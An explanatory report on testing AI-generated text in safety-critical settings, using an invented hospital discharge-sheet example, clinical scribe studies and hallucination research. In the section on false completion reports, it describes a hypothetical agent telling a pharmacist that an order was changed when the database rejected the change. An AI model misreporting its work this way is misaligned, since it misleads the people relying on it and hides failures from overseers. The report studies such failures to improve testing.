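# Quality assurance for AI-generated text in safety-critical use, compared with conventional software testing

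## What conventional software testing assumes, and how generated text differs

Quality assurance for AI-generated text in safety-critical use means showing that the text is fit for a job in which errors can contribute to death, injury or serious damage. A language model writes the text by repeatedly choosing the next word fragment from a probability distribution. Hospitals, airlines and engineering firms use these models to draft prose, code and records on which people's safety depends. Their established methods for checking software were developed for programs in which a programmer wrote every step and someone could state the right answer in advance.

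An invented example, used in the rest of this report, illustrates this difference. A hospital program drafts the medication instructions that patients take home at discharge, using each patient's record. One patient's record lists a dose of 5 mg once daily. In one draft, the instructions are for 5 mg twice daily. The sentence is fluent and correctly formatted, but it doubles the daily dose.

### From hazard to test

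Suppose the hospital program contains no language model, only a template and ordinary code. Its engineers start from hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Here the hazard is a patient taking double the prescribed dose. Each hazard leads to requirements, for instance that the printed dose and frequency must match the record. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the requirements define what the system must bring about in its surroundings, a specification describes how the program will do it, and programmers implement the specification. If they discover another hazard along the way, they go back and revise the requirements.

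The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical-device software, distinguishes verification from validation in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), although textbooks often use the terms interchangeably. Verification means gathering evidence that the product of each development phase meets the requirements for that phase, while validation means gathering evidence that the software consistently suits its users' needs and intended use. The FDA's newer *Computer Software Assurance* replaces only the section on software for production and quality systems, so these definitions still stand. Testing whether the program copies "once daily" correctly is verification, and finding out whether patients with the sheet in hand take the medicine once a day is validation.

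Engineers also distinguish failures from faults. A failure is an output that does not meet the stated requirement for its use, and a fault is the property of the system that causes failures on some inputs. Suppose a programmer mistyped one entry in a table that the program uses only for records transferred from another hospital, so that a frequency of 1 prints as "twice". The mistyped entry is the fault, and it can be there for years before the first failure, which happens when a transferred patient with a once-daily medicine goes home.

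To catch it, a tester writes a unit test, which exercises one small piece of the program:

```python
def test_once_daily():
    record = {"dose_mg": 5, "times_per_day": 1, "transferred": True}
    assert draft_instruction(record) == "Take 5 mg once daily."
```

The test passes only if the program's output matches the expected sentence character for character. The tester takes the expected sentence from the specification before running the test, and the FDA calls this expected result an essential element of a test case. Integration tests then check how the program's parts pass data to each other, and system tests check the whole program in an environment similar to the one where it will be used.

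Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. *SWE-192*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires projects to test every software requirement that traces to a hazard, its cause or its mitigation, and recommends 100 percent code coverage for safety-critical functions. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, an incomplete requirement, or code that serves no requirement. Even full coverage is weak evidence of correctness. For example, a test with a transferred record and three doses a day runs the line with the faulty table but misses the bad entry.

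After a program is changed, a regression test reruns cases that it used to pass and compares the new results with the old. The FDA had good reason to insist on regression testing. Of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the agency attributed 242 to software, and in 192 of those, a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no feasible number of tests can support the confidence needed in systems such as flight-control computers, so engineers also examine the design until they have good reason to believe that few or no faults remain. This requires a design that people can read.

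### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and computes new probabilities. After "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the text is complete.

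A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the network gives token $w$ a score $s(w)$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. If the textbook's four candidates were the only ones, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cut "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show several continuations of "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding gives "the capital of France", and unrestricted sampling gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, gives "known for its stunning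 architecture".

Suppose such a model is given the hospital's record. After "Take 5 mg", it might give "once" a probability of 0.98 and "twice" 0.01 (invented numbers). About one draft in a hundred would then double the dose, even though nothing in the program has broken. Greedy decoding would prevent these random errors. But if the model wrongly ranks "twice" first for some unusual record, it will print "twice" for that record every time.

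The 0.98 comes from the model's parameters, not from a rule about dosing. Parameters are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Jurafsky and Martin cite Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from over 15 trillion tokens. The code is tiny by comparison. In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted the full algorithm for training a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and generating text with it into 200 lines of Python, and wrote that anything beyond this "is just efficiency".

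In a language model, no line of code corresponds to a given output sentence. The same few lines run whether the model writes about Paris or a prescription, so a programmer who finds a wrong "twice daily" in a draft has no table entry to correct. Code coverage also becomes mostly uninformative, because a single request runs nearly all of the generation code. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that conventional assurance relies on a detailed understanding that is currently infeasible for machine-learned components.

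### Three routes into safety-critical work

How much this matters depends on where the text goes. Often a person reads it and acts on it, as the patient does with the discharge sheet, and may not notice a mistake. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian airline that was held liable after its chatbot promised customers discounts that did not exist. Only money was at stake there, but a patient whose sheet lists the wrong dose is in much the same position as those customers, because the text looks official and the reader has little to compare it with.

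In the second route, a machine executes or stores the output. The hospital's model might also fill in the frequency field of a pharmacy order, where 1 and 2 are both valid values and nobody reads the output before the order goes through. Agents are designed to work this way. They are programs in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with software tools.

The third route is for generated text to become part of the safety evidence itself, such as hazard lists, test cases and inspection reports. Software developers already use models to write such evidence. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a language model writes the tests for other programs. A mistake in generated evidence can lead to injury indirectly, by hiding a dangerous mistake in the system being checked. If a model drafts the hospital's test suite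 and wrongly gives "twice daily" as the expected result, the test will pass the dangerous instruction and reject the correct one.

### What the unit test took for granted

The short test above relies on four things that a conventional program provides with almost no extra effort. One is a single expected output. A model might correctly write "Take 5 mg once a day" or "Take one 5 mg dose every day", and the test would fail both. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls correctness in agents "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of answers can be acceptable. In the hospital's case, the wording can vary, but the dose must be 5 mg and the frequency once a day, and a program can still check those two values exactly. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing agents, therefore goes too far for the hospital when it dismisses equality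 checks as meaningless. The rest of the instruction is harder to check and requires a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether an output passes.

The test also relies on the same input giving the same output. With the invented probabilities above, a single run would miss the doubled dose 99 times in 100, so a pass would mean very little. Conventional programs are not perfectly repeatable either. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions programs that do several things at once or depend on outside services, but engineers can usually control that variation. Random draws are only one of several sources of variation in a model's output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that correct behavior in machine learning is often statistical, with no single expected value, so the requirement itself may have to take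 a different form.

Conventional testing also assumes that a failure can be traced to its cause. When a conventional test fails, a programmer finds the bad table entry, corrects it and reruns the test. Huo and colleagues observe that when an agent fails, developers may be unable to tell a genuine defect from an unlucky sample or a quirk of the environment, and an early misreading may surface only many steps later. Developers usually respond by rewording the prompt (the instructions and material that the program sends to the model with each request), but nobody can tell from the new wording what else it will change.

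This undermines the last assumption, that the version is stable. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small models on three tasks, with 30 cases per task and five versions of the prompt. Firmer instructions about the output format helped both models extract data. But when Commey added some generic rules to the end of the user's prompt, one model, Qwen 2.5, fell from 26 passes to 9 on a task that required it to answer from supplied documents and cite them. Thirty cases on a small model cannot show how often this happens in current systems, but they do show that a sensible-looking edit can break a task that previously worked, which is the pattern behind those 192 recalls. Commey also notes that suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing a new version. The standard defense, comparing new output exactly with old, is weaker here because it depends on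 reproducibility, which language models erode, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026).

### The case that it is still software

Many engineers would object that all this concerns one component. The hospital program also has to fetch the right patient's record, check who may see it, assemble the prompt, read the reply and save the draft, and all of that is ordinary code. Ma and colleagues argue that abandoning the old methods is neither realistic nor necessary, and divide a model application into three layers. Applied to the hospital, the division looks like this:

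| Layer | In the hospital program | How conventional testing applies |
|---|---|---|
| System shell | Fetching the record, enforcing permissions, reading the reply, saving the draft | Unit, interface, integration and load tests work unchanged |
| Prompt orchestration | Combining the record with standing instructions into a prompt | Ordinary tests cover the logic; the effect on the answer needs judging by meaning |
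| Inference core | The model and its sampling settings | Statistical evaluation takes over from single pass-or-fail tests |

The measurements support this view more than the literature on broken assumptions might suggest. Xiong and colleagues analyzed ten widely used open-source agents and found that, on average, only 22 percent of code lines depended on the model's output, with a range from 9 to 43 percent. Even those lines are conventional code, and a tester can give them any reply as input. Yet the projects' own tests ran only about half of all lines and caught only a third of the artificial faults that the researchers planted in the model-dependent code. The researchers' test-writing tool then found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. One of the ten agents already had tests covering 93 percent of its model-dependent lines, so the low figures elsewhere seem to be due more to neglect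 than to any impossibility of testing such code.

Other surveys of practice fit this picture. Dai, Openja and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that developers mostly check basic functions and restrict high-risk actions, which gives only partial protection. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted failures reported by users of open-source models and traced 101 of them, 14.3 percent, to traditional software bugs. Another 83 came from faulty data files, such as corrupted model weights. User reports probably overstate the share of conventional failures, because a crash is much easier to notice than a wrong frequency in a well-written sentence. For the same reason, the 22 percent of lines may account for a different share of the risk.

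Conventional tests can still check the software around a model. Kohl and colleagues, engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, replace the model with a mock that always returns a reply the tester wrote beforehand. They log each step the agent takes and run automatic checks on the log. Because the mock's replies don't vary, unit, integration and regression tests work as usual. The hospital's testers could have the mock return "Take 5 mg twice daily" and check that the program detects the mismatch with the record before it saves the draft. This test gives the same result on every run and guards against the error in the example. The testers would still need to run the real model to learn how often it writes "twice".

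## What counts as a failure, and which failures pass conventional tests

To learn how often the real model writes "twice", the hospital's testers can run it on many records and count the drafts that fail. First they need a rule for what counts as a failure. A doubled dose clearly counts, but a draft can also leave out an allergy or present a suspicion as a diagnosis, and it is less obvious how to test for those.

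### Acceptable outputs and severity

For generated text, the single expected result of a conventional test becomes a set $A(x)$ of all the outputs that would be acceptable for an input $x$. Even one dosing instruction has too many correct wordings for anyone to write out, but engineers can describe the set with two lists: statements that the output must convey, $R(x)$, and statements that it must not convey, $F(x)$. If $S(y)$ is the set of statements that an output $y$ conveys, then

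$$y \in A(x) \iff R(x) \subseteq S(y) \ \text{ and } \ F(x) \cap S(y) = \varnothing$$

For the discharge sheet, the required list contains the medicine's name, the 5 mg dose and the once-daily frequency. The forbidden list contains every other dose or frequency and every medicine that is not in the record. Some statements, such as "Avoid grapefruit juice", are on neither list. The engineers must decide in advance how to treat these. In safety-critical use, the cautious choice is to forbid any medical statement that the record does not support.

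Failures also differ in how much harm they can do. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classed an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Davis, asked physicians to grade errors from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). A note that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's own got a 2, and a wrong dose in the treatment plan got a 4. These grades depended on each physician's judgment, so a hospital that adopts such a scale has to calibrate it locally.

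### Four standards that can conflict

An output is faithful if its source supports every statement in it, and true if every statement matches the facts. It is complete if it conveys everything on the required list, and fit for the reader if the person who receives it can understand it and act on it correctly. A good discharge sheet meets all four standards, but any two of them can conflict:

| Pair | Hard case (invented) |
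|---|---|
| Faithful and true | The doctor meant 0.5 mg but typed 5 mg, and the sheet repeats the 5 mg. Conversely, the sheet warns of dizziness, a real side effect that the record never mentions. |
| Faithful and complete | Every line matches the record, but the sheet leaves out an allergy. |
| Faithful and fit | The record says "5 mg o.d." and the sheet copies the abbreviation, which the patient cannot read. |
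| True and complete | The patient may be allergic to penicillin. Leaving this out keeps every statement certain but hides a danger. |
| True and fit | "Take 0.005 g once daily" is correct, but a patient with 5 mg tablets may miscalculate. |
| Complete and fit | The sheet lists every known side effect, and the patient never gets as far as the dose. |

AI-generated text sometimes faithfully reproduces errors in its source. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The interpreter made 20 mistakes in simulated consultations, of which one scribe carried 11 into the note and the other 12. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the scribe's requirement. A scribe that only had to record what the interpreter said did its job, but if the note has to be accurate, the tester needs a better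 source than the interpreter's words to check it against.

Fitness for the reader is easy to neglect because a reply can lack it without making a false statement. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 201 replies that a tool based on GPT-3.5 had drafted to patients' messages. Of the 56 replies that delivered information badly, 34 did not address what the patient needed to know, 21 were wrong about how the clinic works, and 11 were "simply wrong" (some had more than one problem). The rates are out of date, since the tool dates from 2023 and 2024 and its model is several generations old. Still, a suite that tested only for false statements would have missed many of the 56.

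### When refusing is a failure

If the record gives no frequency, the output should leave it blank and ask staff to fill it in. If the record lists "once daily", a blank is a failure, though usually a less serious one than "twice daily", because someone is likely to notice the blank.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a scoring rule for this trade-off. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is better than refusing only when

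$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of $L = 9$ for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

Testers need to count refusals separately, because a program that refuses every request makes no false statements. In speech recognition, the equivalent of a refusal is an empty transcript.

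### Fabricated detail

A fabricated detail, often called a hallucination, is a specific statement with no basis in the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were telephone calls, in which nobody can examine the patient, but two of the three products recorded physical examinations for such calls. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the rash.

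If a template requires text under every heading, a format check will pass a note that reports an invented examination and fail an honest note that leaves the section blank.

Range and spelling checks miss errors that are valid values or real words. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of a scribe that used video as well as sound, 46 of 2,160 data points were wrong. The scribe recorded one product's strength as 160 mg instead of 145 mg, and wrote solifenacin/tamsulosin instead of dutasteride/tamsulosin. A range check would accept 160 mg, and a spelling check would accept solifenacin, which is a real drug. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives an example from a Dutch-language clinic, where the stomach medicine *pantoprazole* became *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for "plant care". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses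 wrong in NHS records* that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found such errors in patients' records, with scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses.

An average accuracy threshold has a similar weakness. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of voice-to-note tools. In one study, a speech recognizer changed an orthodontist's instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Changing "16 hours" to "ten minutes" in a 1,000-word consultation raises that rate by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with a total rate of about 6 percent for professional human transcribers.

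Exception handling doesn't help either, because the program never signals that anything is wrong. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, gave OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer Whisper 42 clips of room tone with no speech in them. The large-v3 version wrote words for 26 of the clips and at least a full stop for the rest. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model, and when the audio contains no speech, it produces likely phrases such as "thank you for watching", which the next program receives as ordinary text. Zolkepli ran the model without the speech detectors that many products put in front of it, so those products should do better.

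Earlier figures for Whisper are hard to compare with these because the audio was different. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, in which about 1 percent of transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences. Of those inventions, 38 percent were harmful, for instance because they added violence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of inputs without speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognizers still wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise.

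Training a speech recognizer to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One modified version of Whisper wrote words for only 16.7 percent of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered 41.1 percent of the phrases in clips with speech, compared with 69.8 percent for the original. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both clips without speech and clips in which people really say the commonly invented phrases. The best of these models wrote words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the phrases. A test that counted only invented text would have ranked the first modified version above the original, even though it missed much more real speech.

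### Omission

An omission leaves nothing in the text to check. In Taylor and colleagues' study, one note left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, an omission the physician graded 4. If every remaining sentence in such a note is correct, a tester who traces ten of them back to the recording will find support for all ten.

Checks on required fields catch an empty allergy list but not an incomplete one. They also accept "none known", which the video scribe wrote for a patient with a prawn allergy. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source and look for each important item in the output. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers did this for 49,590 transcript sentences. A generated hazard list needs the same kind of review, because every hazard on it may be real while others are missing.

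### Overstated certainty

Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study also found notes that were more definite than the consultation. One note wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. In another, the instruction was to take a medicine for one month, when the actual instruction was to continue it under certain conditions. The one-month version is shorter and easier to read, and its grammar and format are correct.

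A structured record doesn't prevent this. Asgari and colleagues, for example, used a template that lists each medical problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. If a model changes "suspected" to "confirmed", the program still receives a permitted value.

Kalai and colleagues measured overconfidence by stating the scoring rule in the question. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question. The questions tested general knowledge, so the result may not apply to summarizing a record given to the model.

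### Outdated and misattributed information

Sometimes every fact in the output is real but belongs to someone else, as with the spouse's anxiety medicine, or to another time. In another of Taylor and colleagues' notes, the scribe confused a medicine the patient had stopped years ago with one stopped the day before. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology note in which the scribe added the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after the patient talked about their cancer treatment, although the cardiologist had given no such advice.

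Searching the source for every drug and diagnosis in the output would catch many invented details, but it misses these errors. The anxiety medicine appears in the source because the patient did mention it. A useful check has to compare the output with the source on who takes the medicine, at what dose, since when, and on whose advice. For the same reason, a discharge sheet that copies last year's dose from an old entry in the record passes any test that only checks whether the dose appears there.

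### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the argument behind it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to solve 79 hard physics problems in numbered steps. Physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found that 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step, so an answer-only check would pass all 24.

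Most of those errors did not affect the conclusion. In 8 solutions, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea. In 7, the error was in a side remark, and in another 7 it was a slip in calculation or algebra that did not change the answer. Only 2 solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One of these problems asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but it reasoned that the amplitude falls, and the frequency falls for a different reason.

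Two cases out of 237 is a small number, but they matter more when someone reuses the working. For example, a model might make a mistake when calculating a dose from a patient's weight, but the result could still round to the correct 5 mg tablet. If the hospital copies the calculation for the next patient, the same mistake can produce a wrong dose.

Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight models to find the errors, with and without the correct final answer. Having the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged by 30 percentage points on average, but it brought no detectable improvement for the 24 solutions with right answers and false steps (an estimated fall of 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3). The overall score, balanced accuracy, does not show this difference. It is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a reviewer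 flags and the share of sound ones that it accepts. Given the correct answer, the eight models averaged 0.796. A simple program that compares final answers would score 0.888 without catching any of the 24.

A wrong answer key can make models worse at catching errors. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of those solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. Of the 99 benchmark questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. The 24 cases are a small sample, though, and the lead author decided the labels for 16 of them.

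### False reports that a task is complete

Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent to change an order from twice to once daily, and the database rejects the change. The agent's code catches the exception, as good code should, and passes the error message to the model as text. The model may then write "The order is now once daily." Nothing has crashed, and a test that only checks for a confirmation message passes. A test has to check the order in the database to catch the failure.

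Fox and colleagues describe a related error in clinical notes. During a consultation, a clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two scribes recorded it as care the patient had received. A single consultation can't show how often this happens, but a later clinician who read either note would have no reason to doubt that the treatment had taken place.

### Error rates in clinical notes

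Three large studies of AI-written notes give very different-looking figures, partly because they count different things:

| Study | Notes | Reviewers | Fabrications | Omissions | Notes with any problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, from mock consultations | Two doctors per note | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | Not given |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits in 2024 | The treating physician | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | 32% |
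| Fox and colleagues | 565, from recorded and scripted consultations | Two AI models; clinicians rechecked samples | Not given | 15.4% of notes | 31.3% |

Asgari and colleagues' 1.47 percent fabrication rate comes from 191 fabricated sentences in 450 notes, or about two for every five notes. Of these, 84 were major. There were also 286 major omissions, more than one for every two notes. The figures pool 18 versions of the prompt and workflow, some much worse than others. Between two versions tested on 25 notes each, a rewritten prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major fabrications from 4 to 1. Adding a step that first broke the transcript into separate facts raised major fabrications from 4 to 25. Fox and colleagues describe the study as vendor-affiliated.

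In Taylor and colleagues' study, 19 notes (5.3 percent) had an error of grade 4 or 5. The 31 physicians were volunteers who judged notes of their own visits, typically about four hours later, so they may have missed some errors. The scribe they used is now more than two years old.

The agreement between 32 and 31.3 percent is probably a coincidence, because the result depends heavily on the reviewing standard. Fox and colleagues had a model propose candidate errors and sent 5,898 of them to two AI reviewers, which had to reject any candidate they could defensibly refute. Only 618 remained. In blind checks, two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 accepted candidates. But one of them also judged nine rejected candidates that the AI reviewers had rated important and considered all nine real failures, so the strict count leaves out some real errors. When the researchers changed only the reviewer's instruction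 from strict to lenient on a fifth of the notes, the share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of those notes contained a failure.

This probably explains part of the spread in the literature, where *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* found reported hallucination rates in medical summaries from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. It also makes a human baseline essential. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations, by the vendor's standard, in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes on the same visits. Before setting an acceptable failure rate, a hospital needs to settle the reviewing instructions and apply them to its existing notes as well.

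### Can hallucination be eliminated?

Some researchers argue that engineering cannot eliminate fabrication. The most developed version of this argument is a set of theorems by Kalai and colleagues, and how widely it applies depends on the theorems' premises.

They start by dividing all plausible texts into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$, and assume that the training data contains only valid texts. This assumption is generous, since real training data is full of mistakes. They then imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can take this quiz: it calls a text valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of quiz items that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the text that it generates satisfies

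$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution. Training to predict text should keep $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. When $\delta$ is small, the bound implies that a model that cannot distinguish valid statements from errors will produce errors.

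A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it cannot know a stranger's birthday that never appears in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like this, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. The exact bound subtracts corrections that are small for large datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is about 19 percent with a billion training examples, but only about 8 percent with a million.

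The theorem applies to models of any architecture, but only after the first stage of training and before developers adjust them to be helpful and honest. It also doesn't define truth beyond dividing texts into valid ones and errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework that preceded the theorem, a "fact" is any statement that the document distribution can produce. Under that definition, a model that repeats a wrong dose from its source documents does not hallucinate.

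For the discharge sheet, the birthday result sets no minimum error rate, because the dose is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall it. Models can still make mistakes about text in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. They attribute such errors to a poor fit between model and task, since the model reads tokens rather than letters. A better model or an ordinary program can avoid these errors.

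The second part of the argument concerns why fabrication persists after further training. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, $L = 0$ and a guess always scores at least as well as a refusal. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit was minimal. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose ones that guess. This argument is about incentives and does not prove that fabrication must continue, and developers could change the scoring.

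The co-authors' public statements on whether hallucinations are inevitable seem to conflict, but they can both be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain when uncertain. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, from November 2026, co-author Santosh Vempala calls them inevitable because models "are calibrated to a limited dataset". A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but it is badly calibrated, so the bound does not constrain it. A deployed system can also give up some calibration by refusing only the questions it would probably get wrong.

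How much this helps depends on how well the system recognizes those questions. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on their 4,326 questions, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 percent, while right answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. Most of the remaining errors were questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. In a hospital, each extra refusal also leaves a blank that staff must fill in correctly.

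## Repeatability across runs, wordings and versions

An AI-generated discharge sheet can have "twice daily" instead of "once daily" in one draft and be correct in the next, even when the request is the same. The error can also appear only when a doctor writes "1x/day" in the record instead of "once daily", or only after the supplier replaces the model. These variations have different causes, so a test that controls for one can miss the others.

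| Variation | What changes | In the hospital program | What engineers can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between runs | Nothing in the request | Two drafts from the same record give different frequencies | Most of it, if they run the model on their own servers |
| Between wordings | The form of the request, but not its meaning | "1x/day" and "once daily" lead to different sheets | Only the wordings that their own code produces |
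| Between versions | The model, the prompt or the documents supplied with it | A record that gave a correct sheet in May gives a wrong one in June | Their own changes, and the supplier's if they can fix the model version |

### Why temperature zero is not always repeatable

Most variation between runs comes from the random draw of each token, but outputs can differ even when this source of variation is removed. Computers make such draws with a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so a fixed seed should make sampling repeatable even at high temperature. At temperature zero, there is no random draw.

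The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Calculating a token's score involves many sums with thousands of terms, which a graphics processor splits into parts and adds in parallel. Servers also process several users' requests in one batch, and the software may split the sums differently for a batch of 3 than for a batch of 30. The last digits of the hospital's scores can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

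Rounding differences usually don't affect the text, because the most likely token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens almost tie, a rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the text then changes too because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Most swaps are harmless, such as "Take" for "Swallow", but on an unusual record "once" and "twice" can also almost tie, and swapping them would change the dosing instruction.

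In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran two small models at temperature zero, five times on each of 876 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text all five times for 73.4 percent of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. Larsen thinks floating-point effects in batched processing are the likely cause of the variation between runs.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. Larsen names two settings, one in Nvidia's matrix library and one in the PyTorch framework, that make the software use repeatable routines. Engineers also have to keep the batches the same or use routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and either usually slows the model somewhat. A hospital that runs its own model can do this, but one that sends requests to a supplier's service usually cannot control how the supplier forms its batches.

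### Right at least once and right every time

Two measures describe a system that doesn't always give the same answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ are right. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

At 98 percent per attempt, the two measures quickly move apart:

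| Attempts | At least one right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | More than 99.999% | 92% |
| 16 | Practically 100% | 72% |

Pass@k suits work in which someone can easily recognize a right answer. A mathematician with a proof checker, for example, can discard 15 failed proofs and keep the sixteenth. Pass^k suits the hospital better, because it gives each patient one sheet and needs every sheet to be right.

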